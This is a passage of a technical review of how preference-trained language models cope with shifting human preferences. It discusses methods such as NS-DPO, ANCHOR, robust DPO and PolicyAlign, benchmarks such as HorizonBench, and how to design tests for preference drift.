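Age-weighting should be wasteful if preferences are stable, since it gives less weight to old labels that are still accurate. Son and colleagues tested this by labelling all of the UltraFeedback data with the new reward model, so there was no drift. NS-DPO performed as well as plain DPO. They conclude that developers who are unsure whether preferences have drifted can use NS-DPO without hurting performance.

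In this experiment, discounting at γ = 0.95 left the model with the equivalent of about 3,900 pairs, compared with 10,000 for plain DPO, and this made no visible difference. The full dataset probably contained more examples than the model needed to learn the reward model's main tendencies. But losing three-fifths of the evidence could matter a good deal on a small dataset, or for a topic that appears in only 50 pairs, and damage to rare topics would probably not show up in average accuracy. The labels also came from a single reward model, which is far more consistent than a pool of human raters. Noisier labels need more data to average out, so discounting them should do more harm.

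### Old preferences in the reference model

Old preferences also enter training through the reference model. Before preference training, Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to write the preferred answers in the dataset, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. They followed the original DPO procedure, so old and new preferred answers had equal weight. With a flip share of 0.9 and a change at step 81, the new reward model would reject about 72% of those answers. Every method in the comparison then started from this fine-tuned model and used it as its reference.

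Sharing a reference model makes the comparison between methods fair, but reward accuracy can still differ from what the model would write, because the implicit reward leaves out any preference the reference model already had. On a pair where NS-DPO reaches the lead of 0.6 calculated above, with τ at 0.1, training has multiplied the odds of the new winner over the old one by e^6, or about 400. If the reference model was 1,000 times as likely to write the old winner as the new one, the fine-tuned model is still 2.5 times as likely to, yet reward accuracy counts the pair as correct.

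Ratios of this size are common for whole answers because an answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so small differences multiply. Length alone can produce such ratios. The example shows that if NS-DPO's models wrote outdated answers, reward accuracy could not have revealed it. It doesn't show that they did, and Son and colleagues report no test of generated text on these datasets.

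A developer could apply the same discount during supervised fine-tuning, or fine-tune only on the preferred answers from recent comparisons. Either would make the starting model less likely to give the old answers. To test whether the model's behaviour had changed, the developer would then run it on the test prompts and use the new reward model, or current human raters, to compare its answers with those of a model trained by plain DPO.

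## How does a model cope with a change that comes after its training?

If preferences change after the last training pair, every pair records the old preferences, and the age-weighting in NS-DPO only shifts weight among outdated labels. A frozen model can still do well if what it learned holds under the new preferences, or if it can infer the new ones from text in its prompt. Researchers have tested both possibilities, though neither test compares how a population chose between the same answers at two different dates.

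### Scoring answers from an unfamiliar dataset

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. They were studying weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Three of their datasets concern helpfulness (the helpful part of HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three concern harmlessness (the harmless part of HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL).

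For each dataset, they trained a small reward model on half of the training pairs with their original labels. The small model then labelled the other half, and they trained a large model on those labels alone. They did this with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and with Qwen models of 1.7 and 8 billion. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on the other two datasets of the same kind. The table gives the accuracy of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. Its last row is for large models trained on each test dataset's own labels.

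| Reward model | HelpSteer3 (home) | HH-RLHF, helpful (away) | UltraFeedback (away) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large, small model's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| The same with ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large, test dataset's own labels | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

Averaged across all datasets and both model families, the paper's results show the large model beating its small teacher by 1.2 percentage points on the dataset used for training and by 2.4 on other datasets. This differs from the paper's title, which suggests that gains on the training dataset fail to carry over. But the teacher also does badly on other datasets, which leaves more room to beat it. The gap between the large model and one trained on the test dataset's own labels is more informative. It averages 1.0 point on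 the training dataset and 6.4 points on other datasets.

Le and colleagues propose a remedy called ANCHOR, which adds a term to the training loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × distance from the original model

The distance is the average squared difference between the model's internal activations on an answer and those of a frozen copy from before fine-tuning. The idea is that the original model has features that help it judge many kinds of text, and that training on one dataset can overwrite them with that dataset's quirks. ANCHOR raised the average gain over the small model to 2.3 points on the dataset used for training and 3.4 points on other datasets. It added about 14% to training time in the measured run. It didn't help everywhere. The large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its small teacher on HH-RLHF.

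For preference drift, a breakdown of the gap matters more than these averages. Even a large model trained on the original labels of its home dataset falls 5.2 points short, on average, of one trained on the away dataset's labels. Training on the small model's labels instead widens the gap by 1.2 points without ANCHOR and 0.2 with it. ANCHOR therefore removes most of the loss from weak labels, but only about a seventh of the total 6.4-point gap. A developer whose labels were accurate when collected but are now out of date faces the 5.2-point gap. Training on original labels with ANCHOR would show whether it can reduce that gap too.

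It is also unclear how much of the 5.2 points comes from different preferences, because a change of dataset also changes the prompts, the answers and the raters. Prompts average 565 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in the helpful part of HH-RLHF, while preferred answers average 389 and 56. People chose the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, while UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these causes. A tester could isolate the effect of preferences by relabelling the home dataset's test pairs with a reward model trained on the away dataset.

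### Following one user for six months

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frozen models detect a change in a user's preferences within the conversation history they are given. A program keeps a record of a fictional user's preferences, with links between related ones, and language models turn the record into six months of conversations. The histories average about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens.

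Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. When it does, two to five linked preferences take clearly different values. The user then mentions the event in a short conversation without saying what she now prefers. In some histories, later conversations also reflect the new preferences.

One fictional user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she wants to be comforted with stories and imagery. By December, after several life events, she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks the assistant for a "confidence jolt", and the model under test must choose among five replies. The correct reply is a three-step plan. Another is a vivid story, which would have suited her in September. The other three also suit the situation but don't match her preferences.

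Li and colleagues kept only the questions that five models all got wrong without the history. This left 4,245 of about 45,000 questions, covering 360 users, and 59% of the remaining questions concern a preference that has changed. They ran 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the full set.

| Model | All questions | Changed preferences | Unchanged preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (the best) | 52.8% | 51.3% | 54.8% |
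| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 38.4% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 23.9% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 12.2% | 15.4% |
| Average of all 25 | 26.3% | 25.1% | 27.9% |

Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. This can happen because the filter removes questions whose correct answer looks best to someone who knows nothing about the user, so a model that relies on its general idea of a good reply will score below chance.

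All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 points on average. Most of the difficulty is therefore in working out a user's preferences from a long history, whether or not those preferences have changed.

When models answered a question about a changed preference incorrectly, they picked the outdated option 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. Since only about 25% of all answers to these questions matched the current preference, roughly 22% matched the outdated one.

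The evidence that models particularly favour outdated preferences is weaker than it looks, even though all 25 had rates above the 25% expected from an even spread. The average rate was 38.2% on questions generated by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% and 24.6% on those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which make up three-quarters of the benchmark. An even spread may also be the wrong baseline. The filter ensures that the reply that models favour without any history is wrong, and that reply may sometimes be the outdated one. A better baseline would be how often the same models choose the outdated option without the history.

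A smaller test gives clearer evidence that models fail to infer the change. Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and cut each history down to the conversations expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. They gave the questions and shortened histories to two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

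| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing about 97% of the history's text didn't help, so its length wasn't the main obstacle on these questions. A single sentence from the user stating the new preference helped a lot. People could usually infer the new preference without that sentence. Given the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event, at least two of three panelists chose the intended new value on 87% of 60 questions.

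Astra still got half the questions wrong after the user had stated the change. Some of the replies may be ambiguous. When Astra and Argon read each reply on its own, they correctly identified the preference it was meant to express about 82% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 10 points lower on changed preferences when it was given ten turns found by keyword search instead of the full history. The search looks for text that resembles the question, and a conversation about a life event such as a new job doesn't resemble a question about how to phrase encouragement. The search found the conversation about the life event less often than a random draw of ten turns would have.

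To make the changes realistic, Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named an event they expected in the next two weeks, used a seven-point scale to rate six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. That percentage rises to 46% if moves of two points are counted, and falls to 7% if only moves of at least four are.

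Some of those rating changes probably happened because participants rated inconsistently. The calculation leaves out events that participants cancelled or delayed. Doing the same count for those events would show how often ratings change this much when nothing has happened. The participants were also unusual, since 87% of them worked in data annotation or AI training.

HorizonBench concerns individual users. If a whole population's preferences change, a developer who notices could state the change in the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The results with the added sentence suggest that this would help but leave many errors.

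### Training for the worst case

Before any change, a developer can train a model to do tolerably well under many possible preferences. Xu and colleagues do this with a distributionally robust form of DPO, which applies the worst-case standard during training. The objective is

min over θ of [ max over P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_{z ~ P} ℓ(z; θ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, z is a labelled preference pair and ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss. P₀ is the distribution that produced the training data, D measures the distance between two distributions, and ρ is the largest distance allowed. Each training step searches for the distribution within ρ of P₀ on which the current model has the highest loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

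The method's two versions measure distance differently. KLDPO uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so its worst case is the existing data reweighted towards the pairs with the highest loss. If every recorded choice favours answer A, no reweighting can produce one that favours B. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another, so it also covers examples that are close to the data but not in it. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the choice of distance determines which changes a model is protected against, and that a larger radius can't make up for the wrong choice.

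Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on prompts from HelpSteer2, using ArmoRM to label the answers. They then evaluated the models on different reward objectives. They report that plain DPO did worse when the training and evaluation rewards differed, and that both robust versions consistently outperformed it. The experiment imitates a change after training fairly well, because training did not use the new rewards. But the differences between those rewards may be larger or smaller than real changes in preferences.

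A single pair shows what this protection costs if nothing changes. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, and the worst case may move that share by up to δ. The most damaging change always takes support away from the answer that the model ranks first, so

worst-case loss = ordinary loss + δ × |gap between the two implicit rewards|

The added term makes the model less confident. For several values of δ, the table shows the fit with the lowest worst-case loss. It also shows that fit's ordinary loss if preferences stay the same and if the share preferring A falls to 40%.

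| Change allowed for (δ) | Fitted probability that people prefer A | Loss if 80% still prefer A | Loss if 40% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 10 points | 70% | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 20 points | 60% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 30 points or more | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Allowing for a 10-point change makes the model 0.03 worse if nothing changes and 0.19 better if support falls to 40%. It helps on average if the chance of that fall is above about 12%. Allowing for a change of 30 points or more leaves the model with no preference between A and B, as if it had never been trained on the pair.

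None of the fits puts B first. Worst-case training on this pair can make a model less confident in the old preference, but it provides no information about what the new one will be. The ranking in the middle two rows is the same as without protection, so reward accuracy would miss both the drawback and the benefit of those rows. In a real dataset, one set of weights has to fit thousands of pairs, so changing how much each pair counts can change some rankings. That could explain how a robust method does better on new rewards.

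Robust training also needs more data. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the fitted weights shrinks at the slow rate of n^(−1/4), the same rate as the NS-DPO regret bound, for the same simple class of policies that the NS-DPO theory covers.

Other methods protect against different changes. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against a change in the prompts, which doesn't cover preference drift. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) comes closest to covering it, because it treats the prompts and answers as reliable and assumes the worst case only for the labels. The paper argues that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and answers, but human preferences will remain noisy however many labels a developer collects.

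*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) allows three things to change, each within its own radius: the mix of groups in the population, the prompts within each group, and the labels within each group. A developer who expects new users to join but doesn't expect existing users to change their minds could set a large radius for the groups and a small one for the labels. The protection depends on how accurate these guesses are. To improve the guess for labels, the developer could measure how far they moved between two earlier batches of the same pairs and use that distance as the radius.

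### Inferring preferences from recent choices

A model can also adapt to a change without updating its weights if its prompt contains a few recent choices and it can infer the current preferences from them. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, apply this approach to reward models. They argue that the model also needs to know how long people took to make the choices.

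Their theory uses a simple model. Each pair of answers has a list of numbers φ, the difference between the two answers' features, and a label z, which is +1 if the person chose the first answer and −1 otherwise. The model averages z × φ over the recent choices, then multiplies the result by a matrix U, learned in training, to predict the next choice. U stays fixed after training, so the model can only rescale and mix the averages.

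The average label doesn't rise in proportion to the strength of a preference. If 80% of people choose A, the average label is +0.6 and A's lead under the Bradley-Terry model is 1.39. Doubling the lead to 2.77 raises A's share to 94% but the average label to only +0.88. A model that had learned to scale average labels in proportion, so that 0.6 becomes a lead of 1.39, would convert 0.88 to a lead of 2.04. It would therefore underestimate the preferences of people who feel more strongly than those in its training data, and giving it more of their choices wouldn't correct the error.

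Response times help because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sun and colleagues use a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up at random until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. The average speed and direction of the build-up equal the lead. From this they derive

lead = ½ × average label / average response time

In the units of this model, the average time is 0.216 for a lead of 1.39 and 0.159 for a lead of 2.77. The formula recovers both leads, since ½ × 0.6 / 0.216 is 1.39 and ½ × 0.88 / 0.159 is 2.77. A fixed matrix is enough because the ratio of label to time is proportional to the lead.

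Sun and colleagues claim that adapting from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even for expressive models, but their proof covers only the simple one-layer model. The Bradley-Terry formula relates the strength of a preference to how often an option is chosen, so a larger model could learn to infer that strength from repeated choices. Response times are necessary for the simple model but may only be useful for others. They should be most useful when there are few recent choices, because even one quick answer suggests a strong preference, which a single label can't do.

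The researchers tested the idea on simulated people and on choices about food. In the table, "familiar" people have preferences like those in the training data, and "new" people don't.

| Model and data | Familiar, choices only | Familiar, with times | New, choices only | New, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, simulated people | 93.6% | 87.8% | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, simulated people | 92.5% | 90.5% | 69.4% | 87.5% |
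| GPT-2, food choices (16 examples) | 67.5% | 71.0% | 63.1% | 70.5% |

With simulated people, using response times raised accuracy on new preferences by 11 and 18 points but lowered it on familiar ones by 6 and 2 points. The simulation generated its response times from the same psychological model that the method assumes, so the test favoured the method.

The food data come from 42 people who each answered between 60 and 200 questions. Each option was a pair of foods, and the person who picked it would get one of the two at random. For people the researchers had left out of training, the gain was 7 points with 16 examples and only 2 points with four. Because these were different people, the experiment doesn't show that the method can follow the same people through a change.

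Neither test involved reading a chatbot's answers. Reading two long answers takes time whatever a person thinks of them, so a developer would have to separate reading time from deciding time. Sun and colleagues say that response times may be hard to collect in practice and suggest looking for other signals of how strong a preference is.

### Choosing answers by neighbouring preferences

A frozen model may be bad at writing answers that suit a new preference, even when the developer knows what that preference is. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for preferences that are rare in the training data. The paper describes a preference by an angle θ, with a weight of cos θ on helpfulness and sin θ on verbosity. At 10° almost all the weight is on helpfulness, and at 45° the two weights are equal.

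The method picks five angles within 30° of the one the user wants and has the model write one answer for each. A reward model then scores the answers by the user's actual preference, and the user gets the best one. This could help if the model writes better answers for the more familiar angles nearby and some of those answers also suit the user. The comparison method also has the model write five answers, but all for the user's exact angle, and picks the best in the same way.

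GPT-4o-mini judged the comparisons. For a model trained to follow such weights, answers from neighbouring angles won about 59% of the time, and on UltraFeedback the win rate rose from 55% at 10° to 69% at 45°. For a model trained with DPO, the win rate averaged only 52–53%, close to chance. For a third model, which had only supervised fine-tuning, the average ranged widely, from 52% to 65% depending on the dataset.

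This could help after preferences drift because it needs no retraining. But Mao and colleagues assume that the user's current preference is known and that the reward model scores answers accurately at every angle. They also tested only two qualities, helpfulness and verbosity. If people come to care about something else, such as whether an answer names its sources, a reward model that scores only those two qualities could pass over the one answer in five that does.

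## Can a model be updated to new preferences without losing the rest?

When a frozen model can't adapt well enough to a change, its developer has to train it again. Developers usually fine-tune the released model further, because repeating the whole training process is slow and expensive. Each new stage of fine-tuning may fail to fully replace the old preference, or may cause the model to lose preferences and abilities it should have kept.

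### Fitting the new while staying near the old

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, survey methods for training language models in stages. They summarise the usual objective for preferences in a formula that, with slightly different symbols, is

loss = L_new(θ) + λ R(π_θ, π_old) − κ M_old

L_new is the loss on the new preference data, such as the DPO loss. R is a retention term that grows as the model moves away from its earlier policy, and λ sets its strength. M_old is an optional memory term that uses stored records of earlier preferences, and κ sets its strength.

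The retention term protects old preferences whether or not people still hold them. Take the pair on which support for answer A fell from 80% to 40%, and let R be the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new fit from the old one. The fitted probability that people prefer A is then

(0.4 + 0.8λ) / (1 + λ)

The model ranks B first only if λ is below one third. At λ = 1 the fit is 60%, the same as training on equal numbers of old and new labels. On a pair where opinion hasn't changed, the same penalty does no harm and guards against accidental damage. A developer therefore wants a low λ on some pairs and a high one on others, but the formula uses the same λ for every pair.

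In DPO, the reference model does the work of the retention term. *φ-DPO* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, uses the model from the previous stage as the reference for the next. This is a natural choice, but it makes preferences hard to reverse. Suppose the first stage fits the 80% exactly, giving A an implicit-reward lead of 1.39 over B. The new labels call for a lead of −0.41, but DPO now measures that lead from the first-stage model. Measured from the original model, the two leads add up:

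1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98

This corresponds to 73% preferring A. The updated model has fitted the new labels perfectly but still favours A. A test that used the first-stage model as its reference would count the pair as correct. Keeping the original model as the reference in both stages would avoid the problem on this pair.

DPO also protects other preferences less than one would expect from the formula. Its loss is computed only on the pairs in the new dataset, so it doesn't directly penalise changes on other prompts. Mixing in old pairs that still hold would help, but the developer has to know which ones do.

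Chen and colleagues distinguish *alignment forgetting*, where a model loses good behaviour it once had, from *alignment conflict*, where two current norms are incompatible. They say most current methods address only forgetting. The standard measure, the forgetting rate, is the average drop from a model's best earlier score on each old task to its final score. If people have reversed a preference, the developer wants the score on the old labels to drop, so the forgetting rate makes sense only for preferences the model should have kept.

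### One objective after another

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) measured how a second round of DPO affects what a model learned in the first. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model on one objective and then on another, using the first-stage model as the reference for the second stage. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (here about 1% of the total) and leaves the rest fixed. They took two objectives from each of four datasets and trained on each pair in both orders.

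After each stage, they measured reward accuracy for both objectives on held-out pairs, always using the original Llama model as the reference. Each arrow in the table goes from accuracy after the first stage to accuracy after the second.

| Dataset | Order of training | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% → 61.4% | 38.1% → 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% → 55.4% | 41.1% → 59.7% |
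| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% | 51.2% → 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% | 45.3% → 83.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% → 95.9% | 51.4% → 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% → 57.4% | 73.5% → 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | 84.3% → 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 82.4% → 84.1% | 85.8% → 87.9% |

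The first objective lost between 6 and 11 points in five of the eight runs, held steady in one and improved slightly in two. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how the objectives relate, how strong their signals are and which is trained first. In UltraFeedback, training on either objective alone already gave about 85% accuracy on the other, so the preferred response is probably the same under both sets of labels most of the time. Harmlessness survived in PKU-SafeRLHF, where its average implicit-reward margin after the first stage was 14.1, compared with 0.9 in HH-RLHF.

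In the HH-RLHF results, the effects of earlier training also persist. Helpfulness reached 66.1% when it was trained first but only 57.8% when it was trained second. Helpfulness training was no weaker in the second stage, where it raised the average lead on helpful pairs by 0.79, compared with 0.73 in the first. The result was lower because training on harmlessness had already pushed that lead down to −0.51. The harmless pairs show the same pattern. This resembles the example above, where the leads add up, although here the two objectives come from different prompts.

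Averages hid some changes in individual pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the average lead on helpful pairs doubled after training on harmlessness, from 0.62 to 1.23, while accuracy fell by 10 points. A minority of pairs with large gains can raise the average while others fall below zero. In HelpSteer2, training on verbosity left the average margin on coherence pairs almost unchanged, but the margin shrank for 57% of those pairs. (This margin is the model's average log-probability per token for the preferred answer minus that for the rejected one, with no reference model.) Bhandari and colleagues call such changes redistribution.

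When training on harmlessness followed training on helpfulness in HH-RLHF, the helpfulness pairs with the largest margins after the first stage lost the most. In UltraFeedback, the pairs with the largest margins after the first stage gained the most. Multiplying every margin by the same factor would also change the largest ones most, so these patterns may only reflect uniform scaling.

Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the second objective directly opposes the first. They compared the directions in which the two objectives would change the LoRA weights and found them almost perpendicular in every run, which they take as evidence against direct opposition. But the directions were just as close to perpendicular in UltraFeedback, where each objective clearly helped the other, so this measure can't explain much about why objectives help or harm each other.

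The study is better evidence about forgetting than about reversed preferences, because fewer than 1% of prompts in HH-RLHF appear under both objectives and the researchers found no pairs with flipped labels. They also tested one model and scored fixed answers, not ones the updated model wrote.

### Forgetting only what changed

Ideally, an update would affect only the preferences that have changed. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) does this for a small network that chooses which of several chatbot answers to show a user. The language models that write the answers stay frozen.

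The network tracks how much evidence it has about different features of answers. In standard methods of this kind its certainty only grows, but PEARL can also lower it. When a user's rating differs from the prediction by more than the recent average error for that user, PEARL adds uncertainty about the features of the answer just rated, in proportion to the squared error. The network then tries more alternatives that vary those features.

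Suppose a user stops wanting long answers but still wants formal ones. If the network discounted all old evidence, it would have to relearn both preferences, whereas PEARL should mostly relearn the one about length. But if the answer that disappointed the user was both long and formal, uncertainty about formality also grows until later ratings show which preference changed.

In tests on PRISM ratings with simulated changes, PEARL did 3 to 10 percentage points better than methods that discount or discard all old evidence equally. When preferences stayed the same, it did about as well as always choosing the answer with the highest predicted rating. These results support selective forgetting in a network of about 100,000 weights that gets constant feedback. They don't show how to do it inside a language model, where one change to the weights can affect many behaviours.

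### How far do a model's stances move?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined what models write, which reward accuracy does not measure. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at many points during training, using 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

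Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly. After training on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was 38 points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration. Most of the shift came in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, became 15 points more supportive. Developers choose such datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so these stances are probably a side effect.

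Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then had much less effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which fits most but not all of their figures. On climate change, UltraFeedback training raised support by 20 points with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in the classic pipeline, and by 27 points with SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference model.

One reason the changes are small is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar stances and differ more in style. To test this, the researchers had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained models to prefer one side or the other.

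With this clear contrast, DPO raised the small Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points when support was the preferred side. When opposition was preferred, DPO shifted the model toward it, but not enough to make opposition its main stance. PPO hardly changed the model's stance in either direction, though a weaker penalty for diverging from the reference model allowed larger changes.

A developer who wants to change a model's position therefore needs preference pairs that differ on that position. Thousands of new pairs that differ mostly in tone would not change it. Even with suitable pairs, stances from supervised fine-tuning may persist, so the developer may also need to revise the fine-tuning examples. The models in this study are small, but their generated answers provide more direct evidence than a ranking test would.

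### What an update can cost

Preference training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks such as mathematics, a decline known as the alignment tax. According to *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have paid little attention to how the choice of fine-tuning data affects this decline.

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods for making unsafe models safe again. DPO generally restored safety best, but it also lowered scores on general benchmarks the most. The loss was noticeable for Llama 3.1 and negligible for Gemma 2. They had first made the models unsafe on purpose, so an ordinary update might lower scores less.

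*Thomson* (2026) reports aligning open-weight models to a written constitution with essentially no loss of capability. The loss evidently depends on the method and the model, so developers can't assume their own update will cause the same loss as someone else's.

General benchmarks can also miss damage to behaviour. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) shows that an update can do harm even when every training example is correct, because the model can carry behaviour that is right in one context into another where it is wrong. In the paper's example, a model learns acceptable behaviour from research data and then repeats it where privacy matters.

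### Training from a written policy

Sometimes a developer knows what should change before anyone has labelled new pairs. A regulator may issue a rule, or a company may decide that its chatbot should stop giving a certain kind of financial advice. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, train a model directly from such a document, in three steps:

1. A strong language model reads the policy and writes many requests that would violate it.
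2. The model that needs updating answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without. The method keeps the requests on which the policy makes the most difference.
3. The model practises on those requests without seeing the policy. At each token, training moves its predictions toward those of a copy that does see the policy.

The score in the second step is

s = ℓ(own answer) − ℓ(policy-guided answer)

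where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives an answer when it can't see the policy. A high score means that the policy-guided answer is one the model would be unlikely to write unprompted. The score measures only how much the policy changes the answer. If the copy misreads the policy in a striking way, the filter will favour the requests on which it does so.

The third step is called on-policy self-distillation because the model learns from a copy of itself on answers it has just written. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's predictions from the copy's, summed over all the tokens in an answer. This penalises the model most for words that the policy makes unlikely. The copy also changes during training, because its weights are a slow-moving average of the model's.

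The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. "Attacks that succeed" is the average across four tests that use harmful requests and attempts to get round the model's safeguards. "Harmless requests answered" uses requests that look dangerous but aren't. The last column averages three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics.

| Method | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
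|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with the policy | 7.5% | 82.0% | 43.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

PolicyAlign scores only slightly higher on safety than the other training methods. Its main advantage is that the updated model refuses fewer harmless requests than it does with those methods, though still more than before the update. PolicyAlign also preserves much more general ability than supervised fine-tuning does. Models with 3 and 14 billion parameters gave similar results.

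The 7-billion-parameter model also improved on policies for law, finance and medicine. On one legal test, the average harmfulness of its answers fell from 3.9 to 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Its accuracy on a medical exam fell from 58.9% to 57.3%, whereas supervised fine-tuning cut it to 46.0%.

All of these policies required an already cautious model to be more careful. None of the tests reversed an earlier policy, for example by requiring a model to answer questions it used to refuse. Bhatia and colleagues' results with DPO suggest that such a reversal could be harder. The first step would also need to change for preferences such as shorter or franker answers, because it generates harmful requests and those preferences apply mostly to ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues tested only single exchanges, and they leave successive versions of a policy and conflicts between policies to future work.

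### A policy or fresh feedback?

Speed is the strongest argument for a written policy. The general safety update took 50 training steps of 128 requests each and used no human labels. Collecting new human comparisons takes longer, because someone has to write instructions and find raters first. If regulators withdraw a drug, a developer shouldn't wait for raters to compare hundreds of answers before stopping the chatbot from recommending it.

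But someone has to notice the change and describe it correctly. This is easy for a drug recall and much harder for a gradual shift in taste. For example, people may come to prefer less reassurance in medical answers without anyone at the company realising it. Fresh comparisons could reveal that shift and show how much reassurance people still want, which an instruction to "be less reassuring" doesn't specify. A policy may also express what a company or regulator wants, regardless of what users prefer. That may be intended for a safety rule, but the policy isn't evidence of users' preferences.

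The result also depends on how well the model interprets the policy. GPT-6 Astra's mistakes in HorizonBench show that a model can reply wrongly even when a preference is stated plainly. PolicyAlign trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that reads the policy, including the copy's mistakes. The finished 7-billion-parameter model resisted attacks far better than the original did with the policy in its prompt, perhaps because the copy improved along with the model. A misreading of the policy could get worse in the same way. Wu and colleagues assume that the policy is clear and usable, but acknowledge that real policies may be long, ambiguous or partly overlapping.

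Raters giving fresh feedback can be careless, unrepresentative or easily swayed by wording, and training on that feedback may leave the old preference in place. For an urgent and well-understood change, a developer could train from a policy first and collect a smaller set of comparisons afterwards. Those comparisons should include topics the policy wasn't meant to affect, because raters who see only answers about the withdrawn drug can't notice that the chatbot has become evasive about all other drugs.

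## How should a drift test be run, and what can it prove?

A training method can teach a model a new preference while damaging others that people still hold, so a drift test has to measure both how well the model learns the new preference and how well it keeps the others. Relabelled datasets make these measurements possible because the tester knows which pairs changed. To find out why one method beats another, the tester also needs comparison models trained on altered versions of the same data.

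### Deciding what to claim

Before any training, the tester should write down which meaning of "robust" the test covers and what result would count against the method. For present fit, the claim might be that at a flip share of 0.3, age-weighting scores at least 5 points higher than plain DPO at ranking flipped pairs and no more than 1 point lower at ranking unchanged pairs. For a claim about durability, the tester also has to name later dates, and for a claim about selectivity, the test has to include some changes that the model should ignore.

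The training data should then cover several change points and flip shares, including small shares such as 0.1, and at least one version in which only one topic flips. Each setting needs several runs with fresh random time steps, because one lucky run can make a method look better than it is. Three runs, the number Le and colleagues averaged over for their reward models, is about the minimum.

### Comparison models

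| Comparison | Training data | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | All pairs, with new labels throughout | The best score these pairs allow, and what age-weighting costs when nothing changes |
| New labels only | Pairs from the change point onwards | Whether the old pairs help or harm |
| Recent pairs only | The last few steps, chosen without knowing the change point | Whether age-weighting beats dropping old data |
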